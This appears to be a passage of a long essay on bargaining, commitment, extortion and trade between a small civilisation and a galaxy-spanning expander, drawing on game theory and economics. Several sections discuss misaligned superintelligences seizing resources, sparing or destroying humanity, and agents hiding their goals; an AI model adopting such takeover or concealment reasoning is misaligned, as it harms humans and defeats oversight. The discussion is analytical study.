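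*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical, because each looks for a mathematical proof about what the other will do. A simple version cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise cheats. Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic under which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S itself. Here S is the statement "both programs cooperate". If S had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so a proof of S exists and both programs cooperate. Later work showed that this also works for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is large enough.

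Unlike repeated play, this could in principle prevent even a single conquest, because the agent would know the expander's decision before relying on it. But the proof covers only a program. To predict what a fleet will do, the agent would also have to verify that the code it received was complete, that every machine able to attack was running it, and that nobody would replace it later.

Distance makes agreements harder to verify. Even if it is genuine, code sent from five light-years away shows only what the sender was running five years ago. The agent could send a probe to inspect the machines directly, but the expander could tamper with the probe or show it a harmless installation. The expander could also inspect the agent's one star system much more easily than the agent could inspect an empire of a hundred thousand galaxies. And if the agent opened its whole system to inspection, it would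 reveal where it had hidden its weapons.

Partial information may still help. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call full access to the other side's code a strong assumption and model programs that receive only a belief about which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation. An agent might also rely on promises that it can check by watching what the other side does, without access to the other side's mind. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study such promises, including disarmament, which is a commitment not to take certain actions. However, the agent would discover a broken promise only after the fact, which is too late if the expander has used the forbidden weapons to conquer it.

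### A shared successor with merged goals

The two sides could build a single successor that pursued both sides' goals, and hand over all their weapons and resources to it, instead of promising to respect each other's goals. No separate parties would then be left to break the agreement.

A local goal should be easy to include because fulfilling it takes few resources. Suppose the successor gives a weight of 1 per cent to preserving the garden and 99 per cent to the expander's goal, with each goal scored from 0 to 1. If the score for the expander's goal rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it, and the garden needs a billionth of the total, removing the garden would subtract 0.01 from the successor's combined score and add only about a billionth, so the successor would keep the garden. The sides would still have to agree on the weights and on how to compare such different goals.

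Each side must verify that the successor has the agreed goals and that the other side has handed over everything, including any hidden weapons. The two sides could oversee the successor's construction together, perhaps at a site between their stars. But one successor can't run a large civilisation from a single place, because its instructions would take too long to arrive. Settlers a hundred million light-years away would keep their original goals for at least a hundred million years after the merger, and might then refuse to accept it. They might also treat the merged settlers near the successor as traitors.

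The agent would face the greater risk during the handover because it could surrender its whole star system in hours or days, while the expander could hand over only what was nearby. If the expander's other colonies later rejected the merger, the agent would already have given up its independent defences, so its safety would depend on whether the successor could defend them both.

### A record of past conduct

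If an expander meets many civilisations, its treatment of one may affect how the others behave. A neighbour that learns of a broken promise could refuse to disarm or to share a border. That risk might deter conquest even though the victim can't respond.

A civilisation's treatment of its own makers could form part of such a record. Suppose a superintelligence on Earth cares nothing for humans but thinks it may meet other civilisations one day. It can't know what they will want. Destroying humanity would be irreversible, and they may see it as evidence that the superintelligence is ruthless towards anyone weaker. Keeping humanity alive would use very few of its resources and might make them more willing to trust it. Some recent speculation treats this as a reason for a misaligned superintelligence to spare its makers.

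This evidence bears directly on whether an expander would spare a small neighbour, but it is ambiguous. A superintelligence might protect its makers because its designers succeeded in giving it that goal, and care nothing for anyone else. It might also spare them for show. If sparing them takes almost no resources, a ruthless civilisation could do it too, so the act is weak evidence of how the same civilisation would behave when restraint required a real sacrifice.

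An observer would have to verify that the makers were alive and living well, and that whoever protected them still made the decisions. None of this is easy to see from far away. At a distance of 500 million light-years, a near-infrared telescope would have to be about three times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to make out details the size of the Earth. It would show the planet as it was 500 million years ago, but not how its inhabitants lived. Settlers could carry records, but they could also forge them. If forging records takes fewer resources than keeping the makers alive, observers have little reason to believe them.

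News of a conquest might not spread well either. If an expander conquered a quiet star system deep inside its own territory, few outsiders would witness it. Neighbours hundreds of millions of light-years away might see no sign of it, or be unable to tell whether the victim had attacked first. An expander's concern for its reputation therefore probably protects large civilisations, whose destruction would be visible from far away, better than it protects an agent that has deliberately remained small.

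### Extortion

An expander that knows exactly what an agent wants can threaten it. If the expander learns that the agent cares only about a garden, it could demand the rest of the star system, the agent's weapons or its technology in return for leaving the garden alone, and could demand more later.

The agent could commit in advance to refuse all threats. Suppose the expander wants resources worth 10 units and would use up 2 units in destroying the garden. If the agent gives in with probability *q* and the expander always carries out its threat when refused, the threat is worth 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*) to the expander on average, which is positive only if *q* is above one-sixth. An agent known to refuse more than five times out of six would therefore not be worth threatening.

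Fearon notes that small states have sometimes fought losing wars to show that they are hard to subjugate, citing Finland and the Chechens. Such states might survive to benefit from this reputation. An agent with one garden probably wouldn't, so it would need to build a refusal to submit into itself before anyone threatened it, and then prove that it had.

The main objection is that refusal works only if the other side would rather not carry out the threat. If an expander can profitably mine the garden, it may do so whatever the agent has committed to. An expander might also have committed to carrying out its threats even at a loss, in which case refusing would guarantee the outcome it was meant to prevent. It can also be hard to tell a threat from an ordinary offer, because an expander that says it will mine a comet unless the agent gives it another one may just need a comet.

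### Commitment races

Each side can gain by making its commitments first, so both may make them too early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

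Kokotajlo argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences are likely to be caught in such races, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will give in to threats they believe. In one example, two artificial agents with slightly different ideas of fairness each commit early to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands. When they meet, each regards the other as a bully, and neither can back down.

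The two rules in the example come from bargaining theory. The Nash solution chooses the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. These rules can produce different divisions when one side has a local goal. Suppose an agent needs 20 per cent of a disputed star system to fulfil its goal, gains in proportion to its share up to that point, and gains nothing beyond it. The expander values every part of the system equally, and both would get nothing from a war. The Nash solution gives the agent the full 20 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it only 16.7 per cent, so that each side gets 83.3 per cent of its best possible result. If the agent has committed to the first rule and the expander to the second, they will fight over the difference, which is 3.3 per cent of the system.

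The outcome of a commitment race depends on what each side knows about the other when it commits. Light-speed delay therefore makes effectively simultaneous commitments much more likely. Drivers playing chicken may not know each other's choices for a second or so, while civilisations a billion light-years apart could commit up to a billion years apart without either knowing what the other had chosen. If an expander's settlers can't change the rules they left home with, another agent's broadcast could reach them before they arrive but still be too late to change what they do.

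The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, explains in a 2026 research agenda why it may not work for each side to promise to drop its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. Suppose two AI systems have each locked in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before learning what the other has demanded. If one is known to back down whenever the demands conflict, the other has a reason to demand more. Each may therefore prefer a demand it can't withdraw.

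Kokotajlo argues that even a future superintelligence may fall into this trap, because the pressure is to commit before thinking carefully, and an agent may make its worst commitments while it is still relatively unintelligent. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument and now defends a weaker claim, that this approach could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. That would still help in the example above, where the overlap is only 3.3 per cent.

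### Surrogate goals

If an agent can't prevent threats, it might still be able to redirect them towards something harmless. To do this, it could adopt a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to be the target of threats in place of the original one.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

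An agent with a garden could similarly make itself care about a barren asteroid as much as it cares about the garden. The asteroid should take as much energy to destroy as the garden, so that threatening it is no harder for the expander. If negotiations failed, the expander would destroy the asteroid and the garden would survive. Unlike a commitment to refuse all threats, this doesn't weaken the expander's bargaining position, so the expander has less reason to resist it.

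The main objection is that the expander has to believe the agent really holds the surrogate goal. An agent that had only pretended to care about the asteroid would let the expander destroy it, so a suspicious expander would threaten the garden instead. To prevent this, the agent would have to prove its motives to a stranger, which raises all the difficulties of showing its source code across light-years. It would probably also have to adopt the goal before making any other bargaining commitments, and therefore long before contact.

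Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models could respond to threats against a surrogate goal as they would to ordinary threats. In 101 scenarios, further training and a procedure that first translated the surrogate threat into an ordinary one both worked much better than simple instructions. This suggests that such behaviour can be built, but the experiments did not test whether a suspicious opponent would believe that an agent had it.

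Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other. The expander might go back to threatening the garden if destroying the asteroid turned out to be harder. A surrogate goal also limits the damage when a threat is carried out but does not stop extortion. As Baumann explained in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), the agent may still give in and lose resources. Nor does a surrogate goal protect against an expander that wants to mine the garden rather than use it as leverage.

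### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the sides bargain that leaves all of them better off however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), for people who let representatives negotiate for them. The people change their representatives' instructions so that every outcome is better for everyone than the corresponding outcome under the old instructions. They don't need to predict what the representatives will do or agree on what would be fair.

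A simulated war is another example. The two sides agree in advance that if talks fail, they will simulate the war and accept the result. They then negotiate exactly as they would have done without the agreement. Suppose each side demands 60 per cent of a territory, each has an even chance of winning, and a real war would destroy 20 per cent of the territory's value. Each expects 40 per cent of the original value from a real war and 50 per cent from a simulated one, so both expect to do better without lowering their demands.

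The main objection is that making failed bargaining less harmful could encourage both sides to demand more. A side that would have asked for 50 per cent might ask for 80 if it knew that no real war would follow. Its opponent should therefore accept the arrangement only if it can verify that the demand would have been the same without it, which telescopes can't show. A simulated war also requires each side to reveal its true forces, including any hidden ones it might need if the other side rejected the result.

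The sides could also disagree about which improvement to use, since one simulation might favour the attacker and another the defender. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can base their decisions on each other's programs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper identifies conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and end up no worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. The results assume that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments.

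The value of this guarantee to an agent with a local goal depends on what the expander demands. If the expander demands everything except the garden, the worst outcome for the agent is keeping the garden and losing the rest of its star system. If the expander demands the whole system, it can take the garden too without violating the guarantee.

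## Trade between civilisations that meet

Trade could give an expander a reason to leave a small neighbour alone even if the expander could attack safely, because conquering a regular supplier would mean losing whatever the supplier sold. But this protects an agent with a local goal only if the agent can sell something that the expander couldn't more easily make or take by force.

### Interest on goods in transit

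Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, asked how merchants should charge interest on goods that travel at close to the speed of light. He wrote the paper in 1978 and called it "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". The answer depends on whose clock is used, because clocks on a fast ship run slow. If two planets are 10 light-years apart and a ship travels at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a round trip takes 20.2 years on the planets but only 2.9 years on board. At 5 per cent interest, a merchant who counts planet years needs a return cargo worth 2.68 times the original outlay, while one who counts ship years needs only 1.15 times.

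Krugman's first theorem is that interest on a cargo should be calculated in planet years rather than ship years. The merchant could have bought a bond at home instead of sending the cargo, and the bond would have earned 20.2 years of interest by the time the ship returned. The result holds even for a merchant who emigrates with the cargo, as long as trade runs in both directions, because an emigrant could sell the bond to somebody travelling the other way.

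The second theorem is that interest rates on the two planets become equal, even though nobody can move wealth between them quickly. Let *N* be the one-way travel time in planet years and *r* the interest rate at home. If interest is the only cost of transport, competition makes foreign goods (1 + *r*)²ᴺ times as expensive at home, relative to local goods, as they are abroad. Now suppose a merchant ships goods abroad, invests the proceeds there for *K* years at the foreign rate *f*, and then ships foreign goods home. This has to earn the same as a bond held at home for the whole time, so

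(1 + *r*)²ᴺ⁺ᴷ = (1 + *r*)²ᴺ × (1 + *f*)ᴷ

The price difference already pays for the years of travel, so those terms cancel and *r* must equal *f*.

Distance strongly discourages trade in goods. Between planets 200 light-years apart, a round trip at nearly the speed of light takes about 400 years. At 1 per cent interest a year, foreign goods would have to be 54 times as expensive at home, relative to local goods, as they are abroad for the trade to break even. At 5 per cent, they would have to be about 300 million times as expensive. Only very patient civilisations could trade goods over such distances.

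Krugman assumed that investors forecast prices perfectly, that the planets are at rest relative to each other, and that anyone can own assets on both. The assumption about motion is safe for neighbouring stars. According to Scientific American's *Krugman's Theory of Interstellar Trade*, their relative speeds of 10 to 40 kilometres per second change a clock's rate by less than a millionth of a per cent. The assumption about ownership is much less safe at first contact, because a bond issued by an expander is worthless if the expander refuses to honour it.

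### What would be worth sending

Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes

½*mv*² = ½ × 1 × (3 × 10⁷)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules

This is about 125 million kilowatt-hours. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 15, so importing the metal would take roughly 8 million times as much energy as smelting it locally. Even fuel would hardly be worth sending. A kilogram of hydrogen releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules when it fuses into helium, only 40 per cent more than the launch used, and slowing the cargo down at its destination could use up the difference.

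Cutting a cargo's speed from 10 per cent of the speed of light to 1 per cent reduces the launch energy by a factor of 100, but lengthens a journey of five light-years from 50 years to 500. At 1 per cent annual interest, the goods would have to be worth 145 times as much on arrival as at departure, compared with 1.6 times for the faster journey.

Sandberg therefore thinks civilisations would probably trade information or services rather than raw materials. Scientific American adds that the same chemical elements are available almost everywhere, including in billions of unoccupied regions. Information is far easier to send. With telescopes 1 kilometre wide at each end and one detected photon per bit, the energy needed to launch that single kilogram could instead power a laser that sends about 20 billion terabytes across five light-years. For very large archives, a physical carrier might still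 be better. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) favours probes with the data inscribed on them when a transmission would take more than 100,000 years.

Transport stops mattering once the expander's machines are already in the agent's star system. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a self-copying probe could negotiate locally with the residents of a system whose resources it wanted, and describes fair trade as an obvious way to build cooperative relations. An agent that cared only about its garden could sell its comets this way, although comets are among the things an expander could most easily take without paying.

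### What two mature civilisations would not know

Two civilisations that had reached the limits of technology would have little physics or engineering to teach each other. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) raises the possibility that an advanced civilisation would be bored by factual exchanges. There are always more theorems to prove, so each side would probably know some that the other didn't. However, an expander with a hundred thousand galaxies could devote far more computing power to mathematics than an agent with one star, and might not need to trade for proofs.

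The agent's best products would be things nobody could work out from general laws. *Scientific American* suggests art and organisms shaped by billions of years of evolution. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) similarly argues that the most important information to share is probably what makes one society different from another. An agent that had watched its part of the universe for a hundred million years could also sell observations the expander had arrived too late to make.

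There may be a lot of demand for civilisations' histories. In *The Long Term Future of History*, Hanson estimates that observers may eventually be able to dimly see the first billion years or so of tens to hundreds of alien civilisations, and may be very curious to know more. But he expects aliens who want to spread their ideas to exploit this curiosity by sending messages about themselves. If many civilisations give their histories away, others will find it harder to sell theirs.

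Information is also awkward to sell, because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it and has no need to trade for it afterwards. An archive protects its owner only until the buyer has a copy, so the agent would do better to sell it in instalments. A living garden would help, because it would keep producing new things to record. The expander could still conquer the garden and make the recordings itself, unless the agent could spoil the garden first.

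### Comparative advantage

A weak civilisation can have something to sell even if the stronger one is better at making everything. Suppose an expander and an agent both want star maps and mathematical proofs, which take only energy to make. The table shows how many units of energy each side uses.

| | One star map | One proof |
|---|---|---|
| Expander | 1 | 2 |
| Agent | 12 | 6 |

The expander uses 1 unit of energy to make a map and 2 to make a proof, while the agent uses 12 and 6. The agent still has a comparative advantage in proofs, because it gives up only half a map to make one, while the expander gives up two maps. If they trade one proof for one map, the agent gets a map for 6 units instead of 12, and the expander gets a proof for 1 unit instead of 2. Both sides gain at any price between half a map and two maps per proof.

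Korhonen used this principle to argue that a starfaring civilisation would have little reason to threaten a less advanced one. Comparative advantage should hold even when one side is far more developed, so both could gain from trade, which would be safer and more profitable than force.

The objection is that comparative advantage shows trade to be better than no trade, but not better than seizure. The AI theorist Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, about a superintelligence that wants all the Sun's light. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the total, but the superintelligence could still use that light. People could buy the sunlight only if they used it to make goods that the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if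 they could.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the argument for trade fails when its assumption that each party can refuse to trade and provide for itself does not hold. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, England can make one unit each of cloth and wine with 220 hours of work, and Portugal can do so with 170, so neither accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than making both goods itself. Horses could not refuse, and when cars replaced them, their owners could send them to the glue factory. An agent that an expander could conquer might not be able to refuse either.

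The example of maps and proofs shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent's star system supplies 600 units of energy a year, and the agent uses all of it to make 100 proofs, which it sells for 100 maps. The expander uses 100 units to make the maps and saves the 200 it would have needed to make the proofs itself, so it gains 100 units a year. If it seized the energy supply, it would gain 600, enough to make the same 100 proofs and have 400 left over. Lowering the price wouldn't protect the agent, because even free proofs would save the expander only 200 units a year. In general, an expander that is more efficient at making everything gains more from the agent's energy than from anything the agent can make with it.

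### When trade is better than seizure

Trade therefore protects the weaker side only if, for the stronger side,

value of future trade > value of the seized resources − cost of seizing them

If the expander values each year 1 per cent less than the year before, permanent trade in the example is worth 10,000 units to it today and the seized energy is worth 60,000. The agent is safe only if conquest would use up more than 50,000 units, about 83 years of its star system's output. If the expander discounts each year by only one part in a million, the threshold rises to more than 500 million units, or over 800,000 years of output. The agent is therefore less safe when the expander is more patient, as is generally the case with conquest.

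An agent can satisfy the condition with strong defences, but then its safety depends mostly on them rather than on trade. It can also do so by being better than the expander at something. If the expander needed 20 units for each proof instead of 2, trade would save it 1,900 units a year, far more than the 600 it could seize. This works only if conquest doesn't also give the expander the agent's methods. A civilisation that has just reached its neighbour's star might lack some local knowledge, but it is hard to think of a skill that a mature expander could never copy.

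Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, applied the same comparison to land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans. According to The American Conservative, they argued that the two groups were more likely to fight when fighting became easier, for example because one side had better weapons, and more likely to bargain when land rights were clear. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, when settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The United States created a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s, and over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties.

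The timing fits the theory, but much else changed in those decades, including the number of settlers. Many of the treaties were also signed under threat, so they are poor evidence of free exchange. The most worrying part for an agent with one star system is that the same neighbour bargained for half a century and then stopped when force became easier to use. An expander's first settlers might likewise trade until they had built enough machines to take what they wanted.

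### Thompson's model of a superintelligence that takes what it wants

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about how the strong will treat the weak. In the model, a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. If humans can credibly punish theft, the superintelligence buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes the superintelligence is too strong to punish and finds three other things that might restrain it.

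One is competition between rival jurisdictions. If humans can move some of their production to the territory of an equally strong rival, a superintelligence that takes everything today will get much less tomorrow. Let *S* be its gain from taking everything once, *T* its gain in each period from taking only a part, and *s* its gain in each later period if people leave. It takes only a part if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

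where δ is the superintelligence's discount factor. With *S* = 100, *T* = 60 and *s* = 20, it holds back if δ is at least 0.5.

This requires rivals that don't collude and a way to reach them. In Hanson and colleagues' model, a single expander would probably surround the agent, and the nearest rival might be hundreds of millions of light-years away. A garden in a mobile habitat, unlike one on a planet, could perhaps move between colonies of the same expander if the colonies made their own decisions and competed for its products.

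Humans may also have nowhere to go. Thompson argues that a superintelligence with no rivals would still have an "encompassing interest" in what they produce, meaning that it would benefit from their prosperity because it could tax them for as long as they worked. The same condition applies, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to meet the condition, since it has no natural lifespan. Humans might be miserable under such a ruler, but an agent with a local goal, such as keeping a garden, would hardly mind a tax that took everything else.

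The weak point is the assumption that *T* is larger than *s*. Suppose the expander's own machines could run the captured star system and produce 80 units in each period. With *S* = 100 and *T* = 60, seizure would then be better in every period, so the expander would not hold back however patient it was. Thompson's reason for keeping human workers is comparative advantage, since a superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. That is plausible while its machines are scarce, but an expander with self-copying machines could turn part of the captured system into as many new workers as it needed.

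Trade on credit is meant for the bleakest case, in which the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything. If humans have already produced a lot of zinc, it takes all of it. They therefore produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if it pays in advance. It accepts if

β ≥ *I*/*E*

where *E* is the value of the goods to it, *I* is what it could gain by ignoring the humans and doing something else, and β is the value today of one unit at the time of delivery. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, β has to be at least 0.8. The humans keep their promise because the superintelligence would otherwise take what little they had.

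Of the three mechanisms, this one is the most likely to work at contact. An expander can't steal research or art that the agent hasn't produced yet, and an agent that needs nothing beyond its garden can stop producing without harming itself. In exchange for future work, the expander could leave a region around the garden untouched before receiving any of it. But Thompson's model assumes that the superintelligence can't force anyone to work and that robbing people who own almost nothing is less profitable than ignoring them. The second assumption fails if the expander wants the star system's matter and energy, which exist whether or not the agent works.

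Thompson concludes that complete confiscation happens only if punishment, escape and patience all fail to prevent it. This holds in a model where humans always produce something the superintelligence wants. Thompson also briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence and suggests that humans might pay it to limit the harm it does to them. However, a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans would be difficult to pay, and an expander that already holds many galaxies may need nothing from a neighbour with one star.

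### Trade across different goals

Two sides can also gain from trade simply because they want different things. Ord (2015) calls this "moral trade" when the differences are between moral views. In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Each thinks this makes the world better, although they still disagree about guns.

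An agent with a local goal seems ideally placed to make a deal like this. It could give up its claim to every distant galaxy in return for the expander sparing the garden. Each side would lose almost nothing by its own standards and gain something it valued highly.

But a concession has value only if it changes what would have happened without the deal. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. If Christopher had never intended to donate to the gun control campaign, Rebecca would have withdrawn her support for gun rights without stopping any donation to the other side. In the same way, an agent's promise not to claim a thousand galaxies is worth nothing to the expander if the agent could never have claimed them. If the agent had a 1 per cent chance of taking and keeping them, the promise would be worth about ten galaxies to the expander, which is still far more than one garden is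 worth. Once the expander's settlers hold all the surrounding stars, that chance and the value of the promise are both close to zero.

The agent might have a real claim to give up if it made its offer earlier, while it could still expand. Suppose it sees an expander set out from 3 billion light-years away and approach at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the frontier is by then only 300 million light-years away and will arrive in 333 million years. The agent's offer takes 158 million years to reach the frontier, and the reply takes just as long to come back. Waiting for the reply would therefore use up about 95 per cent of the time the agent had left to expand.

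The reply might also bind only the settlers who sent it. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that news of a deal with aliens could take a billion years to cross an intergalactic civilisation, so different parts of it might make inconsistent agreements.

The agent could expand first and then offer to hand over what it had taken. This would be a real concession, but the agent would no longer be staying small. If expanders trade only for territory that others hold, trade between agents with different goals complements early expansion instead of replacing it.

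Paying for abandoned claims could also encourage false ones. Ord gives the example of someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and starts doing so in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, an agent that wanted only a garden might launch probes towards galaxies it had no use for, so that an expander would pay it to recall them. This would be close to extortion. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if nobody can prevent threats, a future could lose much of its value, even if trade between agents with different values would otherwise have made it good. To discourage such behaviour, an expander might refuse to pay for any claim outside the territory an agent already occupied.

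The agent occupies its own star system, so it can still offer the expander everything there except the garden. Accepting the offer would save the expander the resources it would use up in a war.

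## How bargaining power depends on resources already held

An agent with one star system can offer an expander everything except its garden, but the expander may see no reason to trade for something it could take. Supporters of early expansion can argue that the terms of any deal depend on what each side would have if talks failed, and that an agent with a thousand galaxies would have more than an agent with one star system.

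### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard theory of such negotiations comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), he considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. Each person's disagreement payoff is what they expect to get without an agreement, and the two payoffs together are the disagreement point. Nash assumed that both people are fully rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences.

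Nash's solution rests on four conditions. No other available deal should be better for both people. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they should gain equally. Ruling out deals that they would not have chosen anyway should make no difference, and neither should the units used to measure each person's preferences. Only one rule meets all four conditions. It chooses the deal that gives the largest value of

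(A's payoff − A's disagreement payoff) × (B's payoff − B's disagreement payoff)

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife in return. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product.

If each side values territory in proportion to how much of it that side gets, the rule simplifies to giving each side its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement saves. Suppose A and B dispute 100 star systems, and a war would destroy the equivalent of 20. A contest function is a formula that calculates each side's probability of winning from the resources both sides commit to the fight. In the simple version near the start of the survey *The theory of contests*, a side that commits three-quarters of the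 total force wins with probability 0.75.

| A's force compared with B's | A's chance of winning | Systems A and B expect from war | Systems A and B get by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 per cent | 40 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| 3 times as large | 75 per cent | 60 and 20 | 70 and 30 |
| 39 times as large | 97.5 per cent | 78 and 2 | 88 and 12 |

The agreed division is the midpoint of the bargaining range in every row. Nobody fights, but B gets 12 systems instead of 50 if A arrives with 39 times as much force. If force depends on territory, B should have claimed more territory before contact, because holding it would have improved the division B could negotiate.

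Civilisations of separate origin could come close to the Nash solution by haggling, even if they do not accept Nash's conditions. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a game in which two sides take turns proposing a division until one accepts. The result approaches the Nash solution as both sides become more patient, so agents with very long-lived goals should come close to it.

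The 1950 model assumes that neither side can affect the other without its consent, which is clearly false for armed civilisations. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where the sides can threaten each other. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but A builds weapons that, if talks failed, would destroy another 20 of B's systems and use up 5 of A's own. The disagreement payoffs fall from 40 systems each to 35 for A and 20 for B, so A's negotiated share rises from 50 systems to 57.5. A side can therefore use its resources to get better terms by threatening what the other side holds, unless the other side has credibly committed to refusing extortion.

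### Why fear of breakdown weakens a bargainer

A risk-averse bargainer would accept less on average to avoid a gamble. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under the Nash solution, a bargainer does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country that wants to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods until it joins. The country's payoff is *t*, the Union's is 1 − *t*, and both get nothing if talks fail, so the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2.

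If the country is more risk-averse, so that its payoff is √*t*, the tariff falls to 1/3. A tariff of only 1/4 already gives the country half of its highest possible payoff, so it has a lot to lose if talks fail and less to gain by holding out. In general, if its payoff is *t* to the power *r*, the tariff is *r*/(1 + *r*). A very cautious country with *r* = 0.1 would get a tariff of 0.09. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, like Nash's, lowers the tariff when the payoff is √*t*, in this case to 0.38.

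Only some kinds of caution weaken a bargainer. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, showed that one bargainer can be more cautious than another about almost every gamble and still get better terms from every opponent. The exceptions are gambles that might end in a breakdown of talks or something almost as bad, where caution does weaken a bargainer.

An agent with a local goal has this kind of caution. Suppose it holds ten star systems, one of which contains its garden. An expander demands one of the other nine, and refusing would bring a 5 per cent risk of a war in which the agent would lose everything. An owner that valued all ten systems equally would refuse, because it would keep 9.5 systems on average instead of 9. But the agent would give in unless losing the system created a risk to the garden of more than 5 per cent. The expander could then repeat the demand,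 and might take all nine systems this way.

The resemblance ends when the expander demands part of a garden that can't be divided, because the agent would then rather fight. The agent is therefore very cautious about its spare territory but willing to take desperate risks over the garden.

This gives the agent a reason to hide its goal. Kıbrıs notes that a bargainer can get better terms under the Nash solution by pretending to be less risk-averse. The agent might therefore pretend to value all ten systems equally. But an expander that believed this might conclude that the agent wanted more territory, and attack to stop it from growing.

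Risk aversion sometimes helps a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave one side worse off than no agreement at all. A more cautious bargainer needs better terms to accept such a risk. A treaty that required the agent to disarm would carry this risk because the expander might break it, so the agent could hold out for extra safeguards. Osborne found that when the sides are unsure of each other's preferences, a bargainer may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

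### Hanson's alien war nightmare

Hanson's *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), a post collected in *Our Future*, describes how an imbalance of resources could threaten even a very large civilisation. In this scenario, two expanding civilisations meet after both have come close to the limits of technology. Each keeps its valuable resources away from stars that an enemy might blow up, and moves them unpredictably to avoid beams. Weapons are useful mainly near where they are stationed, and the side with more of them nearby tends to win each local fight.

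If the parts of each civilisation trust one another no more than they trust strangers, every region would guard against all its neighbours, and the border between two civilisations may be no more dangerous than anywhere else. But if a shared origin helps each civilisation cooperate internally, both would expect more conflict at the border and would send resources there.

Moving these resources is much harder than expanding, because self-copying probes don't make it easier to move large amounts of matter. Hanson suggests that moving them faster than about 2 per cent of the speed of light may take far too much energy, unless the civilisation can recover that energy when they stop.

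Hanson doesn't derive the 2 per cent figure, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to accelerate about 35 kilograms to 2 per cent of the speed of light, ignoring losses. The same energy would accelerate only about 45 grams to half the speed of light.

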